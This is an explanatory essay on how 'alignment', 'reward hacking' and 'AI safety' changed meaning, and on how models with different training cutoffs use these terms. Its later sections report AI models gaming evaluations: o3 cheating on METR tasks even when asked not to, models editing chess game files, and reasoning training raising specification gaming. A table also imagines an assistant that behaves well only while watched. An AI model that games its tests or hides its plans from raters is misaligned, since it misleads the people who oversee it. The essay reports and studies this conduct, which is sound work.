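# How the meanings of "alignment", "reward hacking" and "AI safety" have shifted, and how language models with different training cutoffs use them

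## What does it mean for a term to drift, and for a model's usage to be out of date?

Terminology drift happens when a term's meaning changes, when people use it more or less often, or when they adopt a different name for the same thing. Three terms central to AI safety have drifted in recent years. Researchers long used "alignment" to mean the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, but people now often use it to describe how a product behaves. "Reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score without doing the intended task, now often refers to the behavior of coding agents. "AI security" has partly replaced "AI safety". A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns these terms from text that ends at some date, so its usage can be correct for that date and later become outdated.

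Suppose someone in 2026 asks a model whose training text ends in late 2024 which British body tests frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. The model answers "the AI Safety Institute", which is the right organisation but an outdated name. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced on 14 February 2025 that ministers had renamed it the AI Security Institute. The new name was still in use in late 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, from October, describes the AI Security Institute testing the most powerful models before release, and its directors used the name in late November in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

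OpenAI's *GPT-5* is such a model. Its developer page gives 30 September 2024 as the end of its knowledge, and the released version is dated 7 August 2025, so the institute's old name was already almost six months out of date when GPT-5 came out. OpenAI has announced the model's retirement but is keeping it available to developers until 11 December 2026. The end date limits only what GPT-5 learned in training, so it could still find the new name with web search switched on.

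### Renaming, sense change and prevalence change

In a renaming, a thing receives a new name on a known date. *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (Tahmasebi, Borin and Jatowt, 2018) gives the example of Volgograd, the new name for the same city that was once called Stalingrad.

Sense change occurs when an existing word changes meaning. "Hound" was once the general English word for a dog and now means a particular kind of dog, while "dog" changed in the opposite direction. Linguists call the first change narrowing, because the new meaning covers a subset of the old one, and the second broadening, because the new meaning includes the old one. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) gives both definitions. A word seldom switches directly from one meaning to another. Tahmasebi and colleagues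 report that linguists assume an intermediate stage when both senses are in use, even where no text attests it, and write the sequence as A > A+B > B.

They also give a longer version, A > A+b > a+B > B, in which the capital letter marks the dominant sense. The middle step, from A+b to a+B, is a prevalence change. The word keeps both senses, but a listener should now expect the newer one. "Gay" must have passed through this step after it acquired its homosexual sense and before it more or less lost the sense of "cheerful".

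Whole phrases can also become more or less common. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models can write as if from the years 1831 to 1930, compares two explanations of blood flow. The first, from an 1888 medical textbook, is "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." In the second, a present-day model described the heart's contraction as the "primary driver". All the words in the model's sentence existed in 1888, but "primary driver" was rare before 1960. The two phrases also differ slightly in meaning, since "the real cause" implies that there is only one.

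The boundary between sense change and prevalence change is blurry, as Tahmasebi and colleagues acknowledge. A telephone used to be a device for carrying speech over a distance, but people now use one mostly for photographs, messages and work. It is hard to say whether the word has changed its meaning or only its typical use.

Whether an older usage is a mistake depends on the kind of drift. An official renaming has a date and one current answer. For example, the UK government's register of organisations lists the *AI Safety Institute* with a closing date of 14 February 2025, a status of "changed_name" and a link to its successor. (The initials stayed the same, so a model that answers "AISI" is right before and after that date.) No register records changes in ordinary words, and nobody could name the day on which "epinephrine" replaced "adrenaline", another example that Tahmasebi and colleagues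 cite.

After a sense change, the older sense usually remains legitimate. *A State-of-the-Art of Semantic Change Computation* (2018) sorts semantic changes into six categories, and the word keeps its original sense in all but one, where a new sense replaces it. Because this counts categories rather than words, it doesn't show how often older senses survive, but it is consistent with the assumption that old and new senses overlap for a long time. During that overlap, an answer that uses the older sense is correct if the question didn't specify a sense. After a prevalence change, neither sense is wrong, and only a guess about which one the speaker means can be out of date.

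### Training cutoffs, answer keys and judge models

A model's training cutoff is the date its developer gives as the end of its training text. Models with very different cutoffs are in use at the same time. In mid-2026, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* listed cutoffs from August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 to January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, and warned that the models may not have information about anything after their cutoffs.

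A single date can also suggest more knowledge than a model has. Anthropic's *Models overview* has separated a "training data cutoff" from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the two were July 2025 and January 2025. The renaming of the British institute falls between them, so Sonnet 4.5 may well have met the new name in training, but in the stretch of months that its developer vouches for least. (Researchers use "effective cutoff" for the date at which a model's knowledge of one particular subject actually gives out.)

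An old cutoff does more damage on some tasks than on others. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, studied what happens when training text and test text come from different periods, which is all that "misalignment" means in their title. They trained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on labelled examples from different periods and compared their scores on the same test set. Over five years, scores on a standard accuracy measure fell by up to 40 points when the task was to identify an American politician's party from a tweet, but by as little as 1 point when the task was to predict the star rating of a Yelp review. A cutoff alone is therefore not enough to infer that a given answer is out of date.

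To mark an answer wrong, an evaluator needs an answer key, which is a reference answer or rubric for scoring a model's response. If the model answers in its own words, someone must also decide whether the response matches the key. Evaluators often use a judge model for this, which is a language model that scores another model's answers.

For *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models with Neologisms* (2024), Zheng, Ritter and Xu collected 2,505 words and phrases that had emerged around 2020 to 2023. They asked models 750 questions of the form "What is doomscrolling?", wrote reference definitions by hand, and had GPT-4 decide whether each response meant the same as the reference. The reference definition of an "angel shot" is a code a customer uses to tell a bartender that they are not safe. One model described a cocktail of whiskey and cream, which was marked incorrect.

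The verdict on "angel shot" is easy to accept, but the same method can give the wrong verdict when an old word has gained a new sense. The collection includes "ice" as a term for petrol and diesel cars that occupy charging spaces meant for electric ones, and Zheng and colleagues found that models tended to define such repurposed words literally. If the question were only "What is ice?" and the answer key held only the sense about cars, a model that answered "frozen water" would be marked wrong, as would most English speakers.

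Judge models also make errors, at a rate that depends on what they have to decide. Underwood and colleagues took their answer key from period texts. For 520 fairly clear-cut questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare two unlabelled answers, one from the model under test and one from the key. In trials where the right verdict was known, the judge accepted 2.7% of wrong answers and rejected 4.2% of valid ones. These rates somewhat understate the judge's errors, because the team had already moved every question on which it accepted more than a quarter of the wrong answers to a slower procedure.

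That procedure was also used to judge whether a passage suits a particular writer in a particular decade. On these questions, scores based on comparisons by Claude Sonnet 5 matched human readers' preferences in 68.9% of pairs. The humans matched each other in only 66.7%, on a sample that deliberately included many close calls. It is not obvious that a better judge is available for such questions.

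### Outdated and projected usage

Anachronistic usage is the use of a name, or of a term in a sense, that does not belong to the date in question. Outdated usage applies the older sense or name where the newer one belongs, as when a model in 2026 calls the British body the AI Safety Institute. Projected usage applies the newer sense or name to an older text or period. For example, "nice" once meant "foolish", so a reader who takes it as a compliment in a text from that time is projecting the newer sense.

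People commonly use an organisation's current name even when describing its past. For example, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, date the establishment of the "AI Security Institute" to November 2023, when no body had that name. This is a mild case because readers can tell which organisation they mean. It would be an error only if somebody had asked what the institute was called in 2023.

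Among historians, projection is the more familiar worry about language models. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) warned that models with present-day training would carry present-day knowledge, style and norms into settings where they do not belong. In the later *Chronologic* work, Underwood and colleagues measured how far models' style was off. They trained a separate program to estimate when a passage was written, and compared its estimate with the date the model had been asked to imitate. The program dated passages by an August 2024 version of GPT-4o about 79 years too late on average, and passages by GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, 4 years too late.

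Using old training text does not by itself remove the problem. Talkie 1930 learned its language only from text up to 1930, but the version tuned to follow instructions still used language that was almost 13 years too modern, probably because more of its text comes from the later decades.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in the averages, and the newer models do overshoot by using language that is too old. When asked for dialogue from a nineteenth-century novel, they tend to produce "thees" and "thous" that were wrong for the setting. Usage is outdated if it is too old for the date in question, rather than for the present day, so these words count as outdated even though the setting is itself more than a century old. A single paragraph can contain both words that are too old for its date and words that are too new.

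### What "the model got the term wrong" can mean

A critic who calls a model's usage out of date may mean that the model never had a correct sense of the term, that it has one that used to be correct, or that it used the older sense even though it can produce or recognise the current one under some form of question. The British institute can illustrate all three cases, depending on the model.

Claude Opus 3 has a training cutoff of August 2023, three months before the institute was founded. Its training text cannot have described the institute under either name, so any name it gave would be a guess. GPT-5's training text ends before the renaming. If it answers "the AI Safety Institute", it is repeating something that was true when its sources were written, and it needs newer information, from training or from a search. Claude Fable 5's training text runs for eleven months past the renaming.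 If it gave the old name, a lack of information would probably not be the reason, and the useful next step would be to ask again with the date stated.

The middle description fits renamings better than changes in meaning. If a model defines "ice" only as frozen water, its definition is still correct but leaves out another meaning.

Evaluators cannot tell from one answer which of the three has happened, since the same four words could come from GPT-5 or from Claude Fable 5, so they have to ask the question in more than one form. Underwood and colleagues did something close to this with answers that had scored below half marks. They showed each answer to the model that wrote it, next to the genuine period answer, and asked the model to choose. The reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they reply, rejected their own answer between 71% and 84% of the time, where guessing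 would give 50%. This is good evidence that a model can recognise a much better answer than the one it gives, although recognising period prose is a different skill from knowing two senses of a technical term, and choosing is generally easier than composing.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar gap between defining a term and using it. They gave GPT-4 three tests on each of 100 new terms. It passed all three for 64 terms, which they counted as full knowledge, failed one for 23 (partial knowledge), and failed more than one for 13 (no knowledge). They then looked at how GPT-4 had translated a sentence containing each term into Chinese. Even for the 64 terms with full knowledge, only 53% of the translations were good, and about 11%, or seven sentences, were literal. In some of those seven, GPT-4 may have fallen back on an older sense of the term even though it had passed all three tests on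 the new one. In others, it may only have translated the parts of a new coinage like "doomscrolling", which has no older sense.

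## How did "alignment" come to describe the behaviour of products?

Researchers who wrote about AI "alignment" in 2014 were mostly worried about the goals of machines that nobody had built yet. By 2022, OpenAI was using the word for training a language model to follow its customers' instructions. The older meaning is still in use, so readers often have to work out whether "aligned" refers to a system's goals or to how it behaves towards users.

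### Four definitions, 2014 to 2018

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, wrote of a "value alignment problem" in *Of myths and moonshine*, a short text published on the website Edge in November 2014. He worried that a machine might choose the actions with the best expected outcome according to a utility function written by its designer, but that this function might not match what people value. In a passage republished by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, he explains why a small mismatch can matter a great deal. If the world has n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a system scored only on how fast parcels arrive is not directly penalised for fuel use or accidents.

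For Russell, alignment meant that a system's objective matched human values. He wrote that the problem needed solving "even for relatively unintelligent AI systems that operate in the human environment", which is good evidence that "alignment" already applied to more than far-future machines before chatbot companies borrowed the term.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, used the word more narrowly in its research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) dates to 23 December. Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". This definition excludes systems that have excellent goals but reason erratically, as well as systems that reliably pursue bad goals. They also held that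 seeming to meet this standard is not enough, and that people need a theoretical understanding of why they can trust the system.

To show why tests fall short, they described an algorithm that engineers had set to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The circuit appeared to work in the laboratory, but it would presumably have failed in a room without computers.

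Even within the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein do not use the word quite consistently. Their definition of alignment includes reliability, but at one point they write that reliable, error-tolerant designs are beneficial only if they are also aligned with human interests, which treats reliability as separate from alignment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, used the term much more broadly in *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015), published on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. He applied it to the whole study of how to build advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world", leaving "good" as a placeholder for ideas still under debate. He wanted the word to suggest pointing an AI in a direction, as one points a rocket. His definition describes a research field and includes matters that have little to do with goals, such as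 how quickly an AI might become more capable after it passes some threshold. Yudkowsky credited Russell with the term "value alignment problem" and treated that problem as the main subproblem.

In April 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a much narrower definition, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. People now usually call this intent alignment. It concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If an AI buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, because it believes that they like apples, it has made a mistake but is still aligned. Teaching it about the person's tastes would make it a better assistant without making it any more aligned.

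Christiano's definition leaves out the question of what is actually good for people, as well as precautions such as locking an AI in a secure environment, which limit what the AI can do without changing its motives. He admitted that the definition was imprecise, because it is unclear what it means for a machine-learning system to have a motive. He thought it was wrong to equate a system's motive with whatever its training rewarded, since evolution optimised humans for reproduction and plenty of people want other things.

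### Did Christiano narrow an existing term?

Some researchers complained that Christiano had narrowed the meaning of an established word. Their best evidence is the Arbital page, which Yudkowsky began on 26 March 2015 and last updated on 27 January 2017. Only the 2017 wording survives, which does not show what the page said in 2015 but still predates Christiano's definition by more than a year. The critics also pointed to "Friendly AI", MIRI's previous name for the field, which had covered the problem of working out what people value. They saw "alignment" as its direct replacement.

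They also had a practical worry. An AI that means well could still give people persuasive but mistaken moral arguments, or give them power faster than their judgment can keep up. If "alignment" excludes such failures, people who hear that alignment is the most urgent problem in AI may conclude that these failures matter less.

Christiano replied that MIRI's own usage was often close to his, and cited the 2014 agenda, whose definition concerns what a system pursues. Soares (2017) also fits his account, introducing a talk as being about aligning smarter-than-human AI "with operators' goals". Christiano had called his own subject "AI control" until 2017, when he switched to "alignment" because a colleague at MIRI suggested it. He also thought the broad definition was bad because anyone who makes an AI system more competent, or fairer, could claim to be helping it produce good outcomes, so nearly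 all AI research would count as alignment research. Defenders of the broad sense answered that everybody's goal is good outcomes, and that any crisp technical target is at best a loose proxy for them.

The critics are right that a very broad sense was in use first, and Christiano conceded this once he learned how old the Arbital page was. But this doesn't show that the broad sense was the established one. Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda defines alignment more narrowly than Yudkowsky does, because it describes a property of a system, and more broadly than Christiano does, because the goals must be beneficial. An AI that loyally served a criminal could be aligned under Christiano's definition, but not under theirs. The phrase about operators' goals comes from the description of a talk, which is weaker evidence than a definition.

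Most likely, people used several senses almost from the start, and Christiano sharpened one of them. If so, the word does not fit the usual sequence for a sense change, A > A+B > B, because there was never a time when everyone agreed on A. The narrower definition also did not replace the broader one. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this argument took place, still used Yudkowsky's wording on its *AI alignment* page after an edit in February 2025.

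### How the word reached language models

All of these definitions were fairly abstract until GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 could translate "apple" into French, but it didn't do so when a user simply asked. The user had to write a few lines of English fruit names next to their French equivalents, leave the last translation blank, and let the model continue the pattern. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a researcher who had worked on existential risk from AI for years, describes this as the moment when a problem that most AI researchers had dismissed became practical.

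Anthropic's researchers made the link to products explicit in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), where they defined an AI as "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless. By their definition, a text assistant should answer concisely, ask for missing details, be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and politely refuse to help build a bomb. They chose "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" partly because the words are simple and memorable. They also thought that AI systems were finally general enough for researchers to study alignment directly, instead of theorising about it or testing techniques on specialised systems.

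One simple method Askell and colleagues tried was to put a 4,600-word prompt in front of the model, made up of 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. With this prompt, larger models did better on a set of tests of helpfulness, honesty and harm. The models often avoided harmful behaviour even though none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. Askell and colleagues called prompting a baseline for alignment, but they expected it to have serious limits because a model might only imitate an honest expert rather than be honest about its own abilities.

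"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" also discusses alignment in an older sense. Its appendix describes alignment, "at a very high level", as the degree to which two agents rank outcomes in the same order. It then argues that an assistant could hardly be helpful, honest and harmless towards a group at all times without also being highly aligned with that group in this sense. The argument depends on "at all times", and on the paper's description of an assistant that always *tries* to serve people's interests. A test can only sample an assistant's answers, so good answers on a few hundred prompts don't show that it always behaves well, let alone that it is trying to.

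OpenAI's InstructGPT models, released a few months later, took the word further into product development. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, began from the observation that large models often make things up, produce toxic text or ignore instructions. "In other words," they wrote, "these models are not aligned with their users." Their remedy had three steps:

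1. Hired contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which response people would prefer.
3. The team trained the first model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Contractors preferred the resulting model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original with 175 billion.

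Ouyang and colleagues said that they wanted models to act in accordance with users' intentions, which sounds much like Christiano's definition. Christiano co-wrote the paper, so it would be wrong to attribute the shift to outsiders misunderstanding the word. In deciding what to measure, the team repeatedly replaced things they could not observe with things they could. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so their guesses about what a customer wanted stood in for the customer's intention. Honesty depends on what a model believes, which the team could not observe, so they measured whether its statements were true. They first asked contractors whether a response was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation. Contractors instead checked for more specific faults, including whether a response was "inappropriate in the context of a customer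 assistant".

These were sensible choices, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". But a score built this way cannot separate motive from ability. In Christiano's view, training a model to follow instructions it already understands is alignment work, while teaching it to understand them is capability work, though contractors would prefer the improved model in either case.

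By the spring of 2022, people also used "aligned" to mean that a model had been through this kind of training. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, contrasts its trained assistants with "an unaligned model", meaning a plain language model that only predicts text. In the sense of the 2014 agenda, neither kind of model would have been aligned, since neither was smarter than a human. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, "alignment" first meant getting models to *want* to do what we want, and later came to mean just getting them to do it.

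### A word that many people could agree on

The word remained imprecise in its new usage. Ouyang and colleagues themselves called the definition of alignment "a vague and confusing topic". In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) used a term from political theory to explain why the word could still be so popular. An empty signifier is a word with no fixed meaning that different groups can rally around because each gives it its own meaning. Hardly anyone objects to AI that is "aligned with human values", and the phrase commits nobody to very much. Kirk and colleagues found that some researchers took alignment to be about people's wants, motives, intents, goals, standards or idealised preferences, and a few took it to mean preventing the end of humanity.

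When a company hires people to rate a model's answers for alignment, it has to tell them what to look for. In their survey, Kirk and colleagues sorted these instructions by two choices the developer makes. It can ask about quality in general ("which summary is best?") or about named traits such as safety, and it can either write detailed rules for every rater to apply in the same way or let raters interpret the words for themselves. One team at Google asked about safety, which it defined by objectives derived from the company's AI principles. OpenAI gave ChatGPT's reviewers detailed guidelines on political bias and controversial subjects. Kirk and colleagues count both as work on alignment, although a model could do well under one set of rules and badly under the other.

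When a company calls its model aligned, the claim has a definite meaning only relative to the rules its raters followed. This affects whether anyone can be "wrong" about the word. Kirk and colleagues argue that asking what a model is aligned with leads to asking whose idea of that target was used, and that the answer is often the developer's.

Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, thought that the confusion came from more than loose wording. He listed six problems that people in the field call "the alignment problem", including preventing AI agents from taking over, making their reasoning intelligible, and getting AI systems to solve problems as specified. He observed that many mainstream researchers count steady progress on the last of these as alignment work, while researchers who worry about takeover often dismiss it as capabilities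 research presented as safety work. In his view, both groups rely on unstated theories about how the problems relate. People have a reason to use one word for obedient chatbots and controllable superintelligence if they believe the first is a step towards the second, and a reason to object if they doubt it.

### Has the product sense taken over?

Some recent writing uses the word only in this sense. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, has a section called "Alignment: From Base Models to Assistants". It explains that a base model only continues text, and that further training teaches the model to recognise instructions and to "align outputs with human preferences". Here the word applies to outputs, whereas Russell applied it to an objective and Christiano to an attempt to do what someone wants. A reader who learned the word from this section would think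 of alignment as a stage in making a chatbot.

Other writers resist this usage. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* argues that when companies call a model aligned, they mean only that it looks that way to them. The essay keeps "alignment" for what an AI wants and uses "assurance" for the separate problem of checking. Its section on "superalignment" covers the fear that current methods will fail on systems smarter than people, perhaps because those systems can trick us. In 2014 that fear was central to alignment. People usually need a longer word for an old meaning because the shorter word has acquired another common one, just as they began calling guitars "acoustic" only after electric ones existed.

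Laboratories still used "alignment" to mean more than good manners. Askell and colleagues included deception in their account of honesty, and they wanted an assistant to be as honest as it could about its own internal state. They also considered a fourth criterion, "handleable", for an assistant that responds to feedback and carries out instructions in the way people intended. An agent that went beyond what its user had authorised would not meet this criterion. They left it off the list, but they regarded such an agent as less helpful and more harmful, so it would fall short on the existing criteria too. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* ends with a worry that its methods might make models aligned only "on the surface", which assumes that there is also something beneath the surface to align.

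The evidence therefore suggests that "alignment" gained a new sense and kept its old one, which linguists call broadening. The set of things laboratories measured when they called a model aligned did narrow, and the researchers usually said so in these papers. But the papers date from 2021 and 2022, when language models mostly answered questions. The guide and the essay show how people teach the word and argue about it, not how laboratories apply it to the agents they now release. A handful of texts also cannot show which sense is more common, because that requires counts over a large body of writing.

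### One sentence, several verdicts

If a company announces that "our new assistant is aligned", whether the claim is true can depend entirely on what "aligned" means. The table shows whether it would be true of three imaginary assistants under each sense, ignoring the fact that Soares and Fallenstein wrote only about smarter-than-human systems.

| What the assistant does | Intent alignment (Christiano) | Reliably pursues beneficial goals (Soares and Fallenstein) | Helpful, honest and harmless, as judged by raters |
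|---|---|---|---|
| Does its best to translate a patient's prescription, but gets the dose wrong | Aligned | Doubtful, since its goal is good but it is not reliable | Not aligned, if a rater spots the error |
| Willingly writes letters for a fraudster who wants to cheat pensioners | Aligned with the fraudster | Not aligned | Not aligned |
| Behaves perfectly whenever raters might be watching, and plans to disobey later | Not aligned | Not aligned | Aligned |

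In Yudkowsky's broad sense, whether an assistant counted as aligned would depend on what happened next. If a pharmacist caught the wrong dose, running the first assistant might still have produced a good outcome.

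## How did "reward hacking" come to describe coding agents?

Like "alignment", "reward hacking" was a research term before there were popular products to apply it to. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. In 2016, reward hacking usually meant that training had found a policy (a method of choosing actions) that earned a high reward in a way the system's designers did not want. By 2025, people were also using the term for coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, even when nobody was training the agent and it had no reward to earn.

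### Boats and cleaning robots

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described reward hacking as one of five research problems that could lead to accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour. In reward hacking, the objective a designer writes down has an easy solution that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent".

Amodei and colleagues used an office cleaning robot as their running example. A robot rewarded for not seeing any mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. If a designer rewards the robot for using bleach because it normally gets more cleaning done when it uses more, it can pour the bleach down the drain. They distinguished these cases from side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase while moving a box because its objective doesn't mention vases.

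The best-known real case of reward hacking is a boat in the racing game CoastRunners, which Clark and Amodei described in 2016. The designers wanted the boat to race around the track, but it learned to spin in circles collecting "powerups". Laidlaw opened the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* with this example and remarked that people know reward hacking when they see it.

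Early usage was already a little wider than the name suggests. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of the circuit that became a radio, which Soares and Fallenstein had also used as a warning. That circuit came from an evolutionary algorithm rather than reinforcement learning, but with either method, the system gamed the same score it had been optimised for.

"Specification gaming" means much the same as "reward hacking", and many writers treat the two terms as synonyms. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind popularised it with a list that, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), contains dozens of real cases. But a specification is literally anything that states what the system should achieve, including a written instruction or a set of tests, so "specification gaming" applies more naturally than "reward hacking" to cases without a reward.

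### The definition in symbols

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they called the first formal definition. They compare two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, which one can think of as the proxy that the designer wrote down and the true reward that the designer cares about. J₁(π) is the expected return of a policy π under R₁, meaning the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. The two reward functions are hackable over a set of policies Π, in a given environment, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

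J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises the expected return on one reward function and lowers it on the other.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1 point, but the proxy gives a point only for the attic.

| Policy | Proxy reward (J₁) | True reward (J₂) |
|---|---|---|
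| π: clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| π′: clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |

Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1, so the pair is hackable. The pair would be unhackable if the proxy gave a point for the attic and a point for the bedroom. Any switch that gained a proxy point would then also gain a true point and lose at most the 1 point for the kitchen, so the true reward could never fall.

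But this only works if the robot never acts at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the kitchen, which earns 0 on the improved proxy and 1 on the true reward. Another flips a coin and cleans the attic only if it lands heads, which earns 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the two reward functions are hackable again. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

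Skalse and colleagues say this very demanding standard is arguably too strict. It counts a pair as hackable even if the only problem is a policy that does badly on the proxy but very well on the real goal, and they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They also stress that a hackable pair is far from certain to lead to hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). Under their definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some ordinary reference policy, and a policy is reward hacking if optimising the proxy leads it to earn less true reward than the reference policy. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes, but a traffic policy that maximises average speed would be reward hacking if it made commutes longer than they are with typical human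 drivers.

Skalse's inequality doesn't require either function to be a training reward. R₁ could be the number of tests that a program passes, and R₂ could be how well the program works, so the inequality fits a coding agent as well as it fits the boat. It doesn't explain why an agent would move from π to π′. For the boat, the reason was training, but when nobody is training the agent, the reason must come from somewhere else.

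Specialists had not entirely settled on the name either. The same paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, with "reward hacking" still in the abstract.

### From accidents to apparent intent

In April 2025, a forum user called Kei argued in *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* that recent language models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then deliberately do something undesirable to get a high score. Earlier systems, Kei argued, had mostly found their hacks by trying things at random. Kei defined reward hacking as doing well on the proxy, "the literal way that we evaluate" a model, but badly on the goal.

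The post collected examples rather than measuring how often they happened. In one, researchers asked models to beat a strong chess program, and two models sometimes interfered with the game's files instead of playing better chess. Kei noted that most public examples involved programming, and suspected this was partly because developers had trained their models with so much reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

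In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently of their developers, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which used "reward hacking" for any way in which models cheat on tasks. METR found that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of tasks that test how well models work on their own. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, the rate was more than 43 times as high, or about 30%, and on one task o3 reward hacked in every run. METR thought the rate might be higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function. The figures are for an early version of o3 and may be too low, since METR's two detection methods each missed cases that the other caught.

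METR contrasted o3 with the CoastRunners boat, which had no general knowledge of racing and so could not have known it was doing anything wrong. After o3 produced one cheating plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time.

Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference in a test by METR, which gave it one task 20 times with each of several prompts. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey published by MIRI, reproduces the results. With the original prompt, o3 planned to reward hack in 80% of runs. The figure was still 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat", 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and 95% when METR asked o3 to use only the methods that the designer probably intended. With only 20 runs per prompt, these differences are too small to mean much. A model that had learned only the older sense of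 "reward hack" might not apply it to cheating on a test, but "cheat" worked no better, so a misunderstood word was probably not the main problem.

It is harder to say that o3 *meant* to cheat. Its "no" came after the plan, so it shows that o3 could recognise the conflict, but not whether recognising it affected what o3 did. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its actions matched what the user wanted. Rogero also cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, in which 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. Thaman took this to suggest that models often frame their exploits as legitimate problem-solving. The hacks look deliberate, but it isn't clear that the models always treat them as forbidden.

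The typical example has changed more than the definition. Amodei and colleagues began their 2016 discussion of reward hacking with an agent that exploits a bug in its reward function, and they worried about agents that would tamper with the sensor counting their score. A coding agent that alters its scoring program is closer to these examples than the boat is. But language models can usually explain what their designers wanted, while the agents imagined in 2016 did not need to understand it.

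### From training to run time

METR knew it was stretching the term, and explained in a footnote that its evaluations did not reward the model for its scores. METR took the cheating as evidence that o3 had learned to cheat during training, where cheating earned a higher reward, and had carried the habit to similar tasks.

On this account, "reward hacking" names a behaviour after its presumed cause, just as someone who calls red skin "sunburn" is making a claim about how it got red.

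Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for a link between training and this behaviour. They mostly wrote "deployment-time specification gaming" instead of "reward hacking". They explain that some people use the older term only for training, while others use it for exploiting any evaluation. They counted an action as gaming if it scored highly on an evaluation function but the model's developers or users did not intend it.

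They tested models in eight settings, three of which involved coding. Every leading model they tested sometimes gamed in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest rates, and two Claude models had the lowest. They also compared four pairs of models with public weights. In each pair, one model had been through reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and the other was the version from before that training. In all four pairs, the later version gamed more often than the earlier one, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

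This is good evidence that something about the training makes models more likely to game their tasks at run time, but it doesn't establish that the training rewarded cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not see how companies had trained the leading models, or tell how much of the gaming came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from a general style of reasoning. Part of the increase may also be because earlier models sometimes didn't get far enough in some of the harder settings to have a chance to cheat.

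### From a reward to any score

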